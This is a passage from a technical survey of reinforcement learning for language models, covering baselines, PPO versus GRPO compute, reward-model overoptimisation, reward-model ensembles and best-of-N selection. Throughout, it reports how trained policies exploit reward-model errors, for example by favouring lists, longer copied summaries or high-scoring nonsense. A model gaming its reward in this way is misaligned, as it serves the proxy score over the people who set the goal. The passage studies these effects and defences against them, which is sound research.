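b = (1 − w) × (average of the prompt's other answers) + w × (average over all other prompts),

w = (n − 1)/n × v/(v + s).

Here n is the number of prompts in the batch, v is the typical noise variance of a prompt's average, and s is the variance of the true success rates across prompts. Training estimates both variances from the other prompts' rewards. As in RLOO, each answer's baseline excludes that answer's reward.

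Suppose a batch has 64 prompts with four answers each, and the policy solves half the prompts 30% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. The variance s of these success rates is 0.04. Each baseline averages three other answers, so v is 0.21/3 = 0.07, and w is 0.63. If the policy has a 30% chance on a prompt and the three other answers are all wrong, the plain average is 0, while the shrunken baseline is 0.63 × 0.5, or 0.31, close to the true value of 0.3. Over the whole batch, the typical error falls from 0.26 to 0.16. With 16 answers per prompt, w drops to 0.26 because the plain averages are already fairly accurate.

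On grade-school maths with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, shrinkage scored 55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9% with two, four and eight answers per prompt. The best competing baseline for each number of answers scored 54.8%, 56.5% and 58.3%. All scores are averages over five runs. The gains of 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points are about what a slightly better baseline should produce.

Zeng and colleagues also report that gradient variance fell by 11% to 67% in four experiments. Under the simple variance formula, a more accurate baseline alone can't explain the largest figure, because even with two answers per prompt, replacing the other answer's reward with the exact value would remove only half the variance. However, the formula ignores differences in gradient size, and the researchers measured the variance during training, when the policies had already diverged.

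### What a comparison at equal compute would need

Most of these experiments compare methods after the same number of updates. Shan and colleagues calculate that PPO needs 1.8 times as much computation per answer as GRPO when the critic is as large as the policy. With the same amount of computation, GRPO could therefore train on 80% more answers than PPO, and on 4.5 times as many as a method that uses the generative critic.

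A fair comparison would fix the total computation, including value pretraining and any extra text, and let each method use its own best batch size, group size, λ and learning rates. It would give every method the additions that don't depend on a critic, such as VAPO's imitation of correct answers, and run each method several times. It would also measure training time as well as the number of operations. Generating a token usually takes much longer than reading one, so counting only operations understates the training time of generative critics and VinePPO relative to PPO.

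Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, come closest to such a test. They compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the batch size and how heavily PPO relied on its critic. They approximate how well an update from B answers lines up with the true gradient as

c / √(1 + ν/B),

where c is the alignment of the method's average update, at most 1, and ν measures its noise. Bias from the critic lowers c, and more answers cannot repair that. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With 64 answers, PPO's alignment is 0.50 and GRPO's is 0.37. With 1,024 answers, PPO reaches 0.76 and GRPO 0.85. They cross at about 430.

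The language-model runs followed this pattern. On maths, PPO generally led with small batches. GRPO beat the PPO version that relied most on its critic when each update used 1,024 or more answers, and matched the version that relied least on its critic at 256 or more. On long terminal tasks, GRPO needed 2,048 answers to match PPO, although each setting had only one training run. VAPO relies even more heavily on its critic, and its lead over DAPO came with 512 answers per update.

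When Wei and colleagues counted the compute used by the critic, it was still worth using at small compute budgets but brought diminishing returns at larger ones. On the maths problems, each critic received the correct answer and a worked solution as extra input, which most critics don't get. An ordinary critic might therefore lose its advantage at a smaller batch size.

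## Optimising against one reward model, and against the average of several

Researchers can check a value network by letting the policy finish its answers and counting how many succeed. They have no such check on a reward model that stands in for people's preferences. Gao and colleagues could track the true reward throughout optimisation because their gold reward model could easily score any output.

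### The gold-model experiment

The starting policy was a language model with 1.2 billion parameters that had learned to follow instructions by imitating human demonstrations. It generated pairs of answers, and the answer with the higher gold score always counted as the winner. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons to train the proxy reward models and the rest to test them. They then optimised against each proxy separately with best-of-N and with PPO. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

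One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was a tornado. The tornado's proxy score of 0.90 was much higher than the sponge's, but its gold score was −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the top answer was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and the curves below are smooth only because they average over many prompts.

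### Distance from the starting policy

Gao and colleagues compared light and heavy optimisation by measuring how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They used the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/πref) over the new policy's outputs, in units called nats. Suppose the policy that solves the multiples-of-3 problem 40% of the time changes so that it writes only its correct solutions, in their old proportions. Each correct solution becomes 2.5 times as likely, so the KL divergence is log 2.5, or 0.92 nats. If only one attempt in a thousand had been correct, the same change would have given a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

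Best-of-N does not change the policy's weights, but it does change which answers come out, and the standard formula for its distance is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

That gives 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. At these sizes, each extra nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

### The two fitted curves

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, R, followed a different curve for each method:

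best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α governs the early gains and β the later decline. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Its slope is infinite at the start, so it cannot be right very close to that point. Gao and colleagues tried forms without this flaw, but these either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

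Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data with up to 1,000 samples, before they ran the experiment with up to 60,000. The results of the larger experiment matched the prediction.

The reinforcement learning curve also fits direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve to how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers to those in the data set. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d did about as well as the curve, so these data don't show which of Gao and colleagues' two forms fits better.

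### What moves the peak

Larger reward models made the decline gentler. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size and only β fell. A small drop in β can shift the peak considerably because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak's position. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

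More comparisons also reduced the decline, though the coefficients followed no simple pattern. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstood optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and the amount of data used to train them.

Policy size had little effect on how much the policy exploited the reward model, at least between the two sizes compared. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost as large.

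PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to get the same gain. But KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods, because it also includes policy changes unrelated to reward. When plotted against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO's gold score peaked higher.

Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, so stopping training early would have had the same effect. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

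Their formula also suggests why it helps to retrain the reward model on fresh outputs, as *DeepSeekMath* did. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with the same coefficients every time. The total gain is then

R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is βd log k more than one round would give. Four rounds add 1.39βd. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and it must fail for very short rounds, where the curve itself fails.

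### How much optimisation the data can support

The missing rule for data arrived in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use.

They derive it from a simple model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Even with perfect knowledge of the rewards, a policy that moves K nats can gain at most σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. If a fraction p of all answers suits a given prompt, the policy can at most choose the best of about 2pM candidates, so it gains at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

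With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, the data support a gain of at most 3.26, and moving the policy by more than 5.3 nats cannot raise that limit. With 100,000 comparisons, the limit rises to 3.90 and the useful distance to 7.6 nats. Each tenfold increase in data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 samples. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern also held with a third of the labels flipped at random.

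Plain log M explained 99.0%, and over this range the two functions are almost linearly related, so the square root is much less certain than the logarithm. The square root fit significantly better for the two larger proxies. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts rose from 2 to 1,000 along with M, and some of the gain may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also chose the number of samples using the gold score, which a developer can't do. They tested neither human labels nor a policy whose weights had changed.

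Gao and colleagues' curves show where the peak lies for a given reward model, and the paper's new formula gives how far the peak can move if a developer collects more data. The formula doesn't explain why the true reward falls beyond the peak, because the proofs use a proxy equal to the expected true reward given the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the true reward on average, so the gains would level off.

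### Why the true reward falls instead of levelling off

Real reward models are not calibrated in that way for outputs unlike their training data, and optimisation produces more of these outputs as it continues. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) show the effect in *Helping or Herding?* with reward models that differ only in their random seeds. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences, which made 25 reward models per size and task. The 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models (3 billion parameters) had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

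The reward models stopped being interchangeable once one of them selected the outputs. With one sample per post, the average score was 0.67. When a reward model picked the best of 64 samples, it scored its picks 2.88 on average, while reward models from other pretraining runs scored them 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the model that made the selection. During PPO, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs also diverged, most of all when the KL penalty was weak. The preference data had determined the scores of ordinary summaries but not of the summaries that training led to.

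### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

How large the errors are among the highest-scoring answers depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Suppose half of all answers are good (worth 1) and half are bad (worth 0), and each answer's score is its worth plus an independent error. The table shows the share of answers scoring above a threshold that are good. The heavy-tailed error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1, and the normal error has a standard deviation of 1.

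| Minimum score | Good answers, heavy-tailed error | Good answers, normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 87% |
| 5 | 66% | 99% |
| 10 | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 51% | over 99.9% |

At a threshold of 2, both scores are informative. At 100, an answer passes on the heavy-tailed score only if its error is enormous. A good answer's extra point then makes almost no difference, so selection does almost no better than a random pick. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this in general for independent errors with tails sufficiently heavier than those of the true reward.

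Their main result concerns the KL penalty. If the starting policy's scores have a heavy tail, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The construction is short. Take all outputs that score above some large t, and raise their total probability to c/t. They score at least t, so they add at least c to the average. The cost is approximately

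KL ≈ (c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(score above t)].

With the 1/x³ tail and c = 10, the average score rises by about 15 whatever the value of t. The KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.15 nats at t = 1,000, 0.02 at t = 10,000 and 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. In the last case, 99,999 outputs in 100,000 are what the starting policy would have written. If the true reward has a light tail, its average must therefore stay close to where it began. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for this outcome, in which the score is huge but quality does not improve. With an exponential tail, the same change to the policy produces a divergence of about 10 nats however large t is, so this method cannot raise the score while keeping the divergence negligible.

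For light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, they prove that the true reward of the best policy instead grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

Training won't necessarily find a bad policy with low KL divergence, even if one exists. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence will both grow. A developer can rule out the problem by capping the reward, but a cap can do harm where huge values are real. For example, an agent that trades shares needs to account for rare, enormous losses.

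Kwa and colleagues tested whether actual reward models have heavy tails, using two models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On text from a chat model, the larger one's scores looked roughly normal. On random strings of tokens, its tail was ambiguous, while the smaller one's looked normal. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. The best one they found would be useless to a policy, because writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.026. A stronger search might find strings that a policy could exploit more, but the evidence so far suggests light tails.

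Light-tailed, independent errors would not cause the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, and a variant of their example shows how little dependence is needed. Let quality be normal with standard deviation 1. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 are scored with a normal error of mean zero and standard deviation 2, and all others are scored without error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet as the minimum score increases, average quality rises and then falls, as true reward did in the experiments. It is 0.56 among answers that score above 0, 0.74 among those above 1, and 0.34 among those above 3. Excellent answers are rare, so nearly all the highest scores belong to middling answers with large positive errors.

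### A small average error can still produce a bad policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on held-out data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues show that a low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy available.

Suppose one in 10,000 of a policy's answers is the confident nonsense from the earlier best-of-N example, which has a true reward of −2 but a score of 10. Half of the rest are good, with a true reward of 1, half are poor, with a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them all correctly. Its average error is only 0.0012, and fewer than one random comparison in 5,000 involves the nonsense. But a policy that maximises the score writes only the nonsense, so its average true reward drops from about 0.5 to −2.

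A KL penalty helps if it is strong enough. The best policy under a penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score / penalty weight) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a weight of 2, nonsense makes up 1.1% of the output and the true reward rises to 0.59. With a weight of 1, nonsense makes up 54% and the true reward falls to −0.75. The developer can't work out the safe weight from the average error, because the safe weight depends on how high the worst mistake scores and how rare that mistake is.

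In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained an agent and a reward model together, using the agent's behaviour for the comparisons, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, giving the first agent more practice between rounds of comparisons improved its own results but made the later agents worse. The comparisons came mostly from good running when the first agent had 8 million steps of practice, but also covered bad running when it had 1 million. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model trained with the better agent had seen too little of the poor behaviour that every new agent starts with.

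McKinney and colleagues also built a small two-room world where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The first agent rarely visited the outer room, and a single reward model sometimes wrongly gave places there a high score. New agents then headed for those places, and many ended up with almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward models instead, every new agent did at least as well as the first one. These errors arose in different places in different models, so averaging reduced them.

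### Three ways to combine reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this idea on language models. An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same answer, and they compared three rules for combining the scores r₁ to rₖ:

- mean: the average of the scores
- worst case: the lowest of the scores
- variance-penalised: the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

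Suppose five models score an answer at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all five score a rival at 1.5. The mean rule gives the first answer 2 and so selects it, although only one model scores it above the rival. The worst-case rule gives it 1, and the variance-penalised rule gives it 0, since the variance is 4 and λ = 0.5. Both of these rules therefore select the rival. Like TD3, which uses the smaller of two critics' estimates, the worst-case rule sometimes undervalues a good option.

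Coste and colleagues followed the set-up of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They also ran versions in which a random 25% of the labels were wrong, because human labellers often disagree. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, which differed only in data order and the random starting weights of the output layer.

For best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples and reward models of 44 million parameters, the mean, worst-case and variance-penalised rules all beat a single reward model, by about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. The mean rule overoptimised when the labels were noisy, but the other two did not overoptimise with either kind of label.

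The decline in gold score was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced the decline but did not stop it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without visibly lowering the final score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. Under the mean rule with noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training, which suggests that the policy was finding outputs that some members overrated. Under the variance-penalised rule, it grew by only about 20%.

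Coste and colleagues found that an ensemble of four or five reward models was enough, and that ensembles still helped with larger reward models or more data. All five members had learned from the same wrong labels, so the ensemble must have helped by cancelling random errors from training, not by correcting the labels.

Training several full reward models takes a lot of memory and time. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead gave one reward model three output layers, and reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models. The three outputs share every layer except the last, so their scores can differ only in how that layer uses the same internal features.

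### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion, partly because they used human preferences instead of labels from a gold model. From 25 reward models of each size, they built two kinds of five-member ensemble: one whose members shared a pretraining run but had different fine-tuning seeds, and one whose members each came from a different pretraining run. They used a larger reward model to evaluate the results.

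A reward model's scores have no fixed zero point, so one member might score every answer to a prompt 3 points higher than another does. The lowest score would then always come from the same member. To prevent this when combining scores, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

The next table shows how often the answer selected with the mean rule beat one from the starting policy. The summaries are the best of 64 samples, and the dialogue replies are the best of 32.

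| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did best every time. Averaging the members' rewards was usually the best way to combine them, or close to it, and the cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on summaries. By contrast, averaging failed in Coste and colleagues' noisy runs. Those runs used much smaller reward models and far more samples, which gives one bad member more chances to skew the average.

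The difference is starker with reinforcement learning. The larger judge gave the following scores to policies trained with PPO on dialogue against 220-million-parameter reward models, using the mean rule.

| KL penalty weight | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
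| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the policy stays near its starting point, so the choice of reward model hardly matters. As the penalty weakens, the performance of a policy trained against a single reward model peaks and then collapses. Averaging reward models with different pretraining seeds gives a higher peak at a weaker penalty, but performance still declines after it.

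The ensemble did not correct errors that all its members made. In dialogue, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training against the pretraining-seed ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In summarisation, the summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that far from the training data, all the reward models extrapolate in the same direction, so their scores agree but are wrong.

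The larger judge may have scored the answers too highly because it was trained on the same preferences. Further optimisation lowered the scores in more cases when the judge was a separate language model that had not been trained on those preferences.

### How far averaging can reduce the error

The limit on averaging follows from a short calculation. Suppose each of k reward models has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

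[kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] / k² = σ²[r + (1 − r)/k].

As k grows, the second term vanishes and the variance approaches rσ². With r = 0.5, averaging five members reduces the variance to 60% of a single model's, and adding more can't reduce it below 50%. Averaging k correlated members reduces variance as much as averaging k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/r.

In the earlier best-of-16 example, the poor reward model's pick was worth 0.56 and the simple rule's pick was worth 1.06. Averaging over different reward models removes the part of the persistent error that they do not share.

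| Correlation between members' errors | One member | Five members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Five reward models with independent errors only match the simple rule. If the correlation between the models' errors is above about 0.2, no ensemble can match it, however large. At a correlation of 0.5, adding a sixth model is almost pointless, and it would be more useful to make the existing five less alike. This fits the advantage of ensembles whose members have different pretraining seeds.

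### What disagreement between the members can reveal

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, August 2026) applies the same calculation to search. If an ensemble's average error has variance v and a light tail, and the ensemble picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant offset. The loss in quality compared with the best candidate is at most twice that. Averaging lowers the bound by lowering v. More search raises it slowly, by 58% when K goes from 16 to 1,000.

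The variance-penalised rule relies on disagreement as a warning sign, and here the calculation is discouraging. With equal variances and no differences in offset, the expected disagreement among k members is

σ²(1 − r)(k − 1)/k.

Disagreement among the ensemble's members measures only the part of the error that averaging already reduces. The part they share remains after averaging, and it doesn't affect the disagreement because it shifts every member's score by the same amount. If all five members score lists half a point too high, the average is also half a point too high, and the disagreement is unchanged.

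If lists really are half a point better, an ensemble that rates them correctly gives the same scores as one that overrates them by half a point when they are no better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from an ensemble's own scores can separate the two cases, so finding a shared error requires an outside measure of quality.

One audit used grade-school maths problems, whose answers a program could check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five reward models scored them, alone and in every possible combination. Over 120 test problems, the mean of all five reward models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the individual models did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also overstated quality less. None of five alternatives, including the worst-case rule, a variance penalty and weights based on the measured covariances,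 picked significantly better answers than the plain mean. Only 3% of the language model's attempts were correct, so the audit had little power to detect small differences.

In an earlier audit, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies an error correlation of roughly 0.55. This may overstate the correlation, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another learned model, and any mistake by that model looks like an error that all four share. Comparing the ensemble with two outside measures of quality removes this distortion if the errors of those two measures are unrelated. An exact answer check and a learned judge might meet this condition, but two similar language models probably wouldn't. The audit had no such pair outside maths, because the two learned judges available for open-ended prompts ranked answers in partly opposite orders, with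 a correlation of −0.21.

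## Choosing among sampled answers: learned scorers and majority voting

Averaging reward models combines several scores for one answer. When a question has a short final answer, a system can instead sample many solutions from the language model and return the most common final answer. This majority vote needs no learned scorer, and the winning answer doesn't need more than half the votes. The method doesn't work for essays, because no two of them match.

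The alternative is best-of-N with a learned scorer, which depends on the single highest score instead of on what the language model usually writes.

### Two opposite examples

Suppose 40% of solutions to the multiples-of-3 problem reach the right answer, 63, and 20% share a common mistake. Another 1% are confident nonsense, and the remaining 39% are spread over answers that rarely repeat. The scorer ranks every right solution above every ordinary wrong one, but it always gives the nonsense the top score. Best-of-N succeeds if the sample contains at least one right solution and no nonsense, which has probability 0.99ᴺ − 0.59ᴺ.

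| Solutions sampled | Nonsense present | Best-of-N right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40% | 40% |
| 8 | 8% | 91% | 76% |
| 64 | 47% | 53% | 98% |
| 256 | 92% | 8% | over 99.9% |

Best-of-N does better than majority voting with 8 sampled solutions but far worse with 256. The scorer consistently overrates some nonsensical solutions, so each extra sample raises the chance that one appears and gets selected.

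On a harder question, majority voting can do worse than best-of-N. Suppose 30% of solutions are right, 50% give the same wrong answer, and 20% give various other wrong answers. Scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 1 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones. With 8 solutions, the vote is right 26% of the time and best-of-N 62%. With 256 solutions, the vote is almost never right, while best-of-N reaches 88%.

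The scorer that fails in the first example has a ranking accuracy of 98%, while the one that succeeds in the second has only 76%. A scorer with perfect accuracy would be optimal for best-of-N, but how well an imperfect scorer performs depends heavily on which comparisons it gets wrong.

### Tail competition

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) accounts for both outcomes by treating the scores of right and wrong solutions as two separate distributions. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring right solution outscores every wrong one.

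The first extra sample depends on ordinary comparisons. Let p be the chance that a solution is right and A the scorer's ranking accuracy on this question. Two samples are both right with probability p². With probability 2p(1 − p) there is one of each, and the scorer then picks the right one with probability A. Subtracting the single-sample accuracy p gives a change of

p(1 − p)(2A − 1),

so a second sample helps whenever A is above one half. With very many samples, only the upper tails of the two distributions matter. Together, these two conditions give four patterns.

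| Right solution usually scores higher in a pair | Group with the higher extreme scores | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | Rises towards 100% |
| Yes | Wrong | Rises, then falls towards 0 |
| No | Right | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| No | Wrong | Falls towards 0 |

The harder question follows the first pattern. The example with the nonsense follows the second, which has the same shape as the gold-reward curves in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

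If both groups have normally distributed scores, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), where μ is the group's mean and σ its standard deviation. The mean matters most when n is small, and the spread matters more as n grows. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls if right solutions have the higher mean but wrong ones have the wider spread. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate turning point,

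n* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)].

Suppose right solutions score one point higher on average than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong solutions have a standard deviation of 1.5, the turning point is 7 samples. At 1.3 it is about 260, and at 1.2 about 270,000. The formula is only a rough guide, because it ignores how common right solutions are and because accuracy doesn't peak exactly where the maxima cross.

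The failure rate can fall slowly as samples are added, even when correct solutions have the higher extreme scores. On the harder question, a perfect selector would fail 6% of the time with 8 samples and practically never with 256, while the imperfect scorer fails 38% of the time with 8 samples and 12% with 256. In general, a perfect selector's failure rate falls exponentially with the number of samples, N. Yano and colleagues show that when scores are normally distributed, an imperfect scorer's failure rate falls roughly as a power of N, or more slowly.

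To see which pattern real scorers follow, they applied six reward models to 10,000 solutions for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right solutions had higher average scores, but wrong ones often had a wider spread, a combination that indicates a risk of oversampling.

One can check for the warning sign without knowing which solutions are right. Yano and colleagues' method fits two normal distributions to the scores for one question and assumes that the group with the higher mean contains the right solutions. If the lower group has the wider spread, the method calculates n* and stops sampling at that number, with a minimum of 32 samples. They tested it in most detail on the reward model with the most frequent declines in accuracy. Early stopping beat ordinary best-of-N with far fewer samples where accuracy declined as samples were added, but it did not improve accuracy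 where accuracy kept rising.

The weak point is the assumption about the two groups. In the first example, the fit could identify the high-scoring nonsense as the group of correct solutions, which would make the calculated stopping point meaningless. Yano and colleagues include a safeguard and report that such mix-ups are rare in practice.

### Holding a vote among the winners

Best-of-N can also be unreliable even when its accuracy doesn't fall as N grows. In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) examined a maths question that the language model Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 30% of the time. Best-of-N raised the success rate, but it stayed below 80% even for large N because the scores of right and wrong solutions overlapped. For about 175 of 500 questions, best-of-64 succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, so the result depended heavily on which solutions the model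 sampled.

If best-of-N picks the right answer 60% of the time, repeating the whole procedure and taking the most common result would nearly always be right. That would take many times more samples. Majority-of-the-Bests gets a similar effect by reusing one pool of N solutions:

1. Draw m solutions at random from the pool, allowing repeats.
2. Keep the final answer of the highest-scoring one.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and return the most common final answer.

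The extra draws take almost no compute, because the solutions and their scores already exist. The subsets have to be much smaller than the pool. If m equals N, the top-scoring solution in the pool appears in about 63% of subsets and is selected from all of them, so the method returns the same answer as best-of-N. With a pool of 64 and subsets of 8, that solution appears in only 12% of subsets.

This method would handle both earlier examples. With a pool of 256 and subsets of 16, the nonsense appears in about 15% of subsets, and the scorer picks 63 in nearly all the others. On the harder question, the scorer picks the right answer in about 70% of subsets, although that answer makes up only 30% of the pool. The method still fails if the scorer picks one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

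Rakhsha and colleagues tested it on five benchmarks with three language models and two reward models. It improved on best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations.

### Penalising unfamiliar solutions

Another remedy is to lower the scores of solutions on which the reward model is likely to be unreliable, much as conservative Q-learning lowers the values of untested actions. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, proposed a method for this in April 2026. They train a small network on typical solutions to reproduce the reward model's internal features. Its predictions are good for solutions like those and poor for unusual ones, so its error α measures unfamiliarity. The system then picks the solution with the highest

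score − λα,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The training needs no labels.

They sampled up to 512 solutions per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each table cell gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
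| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, the only benchmark whose training questions the small network had seen. The last column shows that ignoring the reward model's scores and picking the most familiar-looking solution worked better on the other two benchmarks and nearly as well on GSM8K. Choosing the most typical solution resembles majority voting, so a plain majority vote would have been a useful comparison.

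The choice of features also matters. On GSM8K, the best penalty strength gave 81.0% at N = 512. When the network learned to reproduce the features of a random network instead, the best result was 74.9%.

### How sampled labels misjudge steps

The scorers described so far rate whole solutions. A process reward model scores each step, which should help it detect a solution that goes wrong halfway. Human step labels are expensive, so many developers label steps by sampling continuations from a model. The usual rule is to sample eight continuations from a given step and label the step correct if any of them reaches the right answer.

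Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that such labels estimate the value function, which is the chance of eventual success, rather than whether the step is correct. A step can be wrong and still likely to lead to success, or correct and unlikely to.

A wrong step is labeled "correct" if any of the eight continuations recovers from the mistake. After "There are seven multiples of 3", 5% of continuations still reach 63, so at least one of eight does with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. In a hard problem where only 10% of continuations from a correct step succeed, all eight fail 43% of the time, and the step is labeled "wrong".

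Under this rule, sampling more continuations would make the second error less common but the first more common. Requiring several successes has the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one to seven successes out of eight, and the resulting scorers got worse as the threshold rose.

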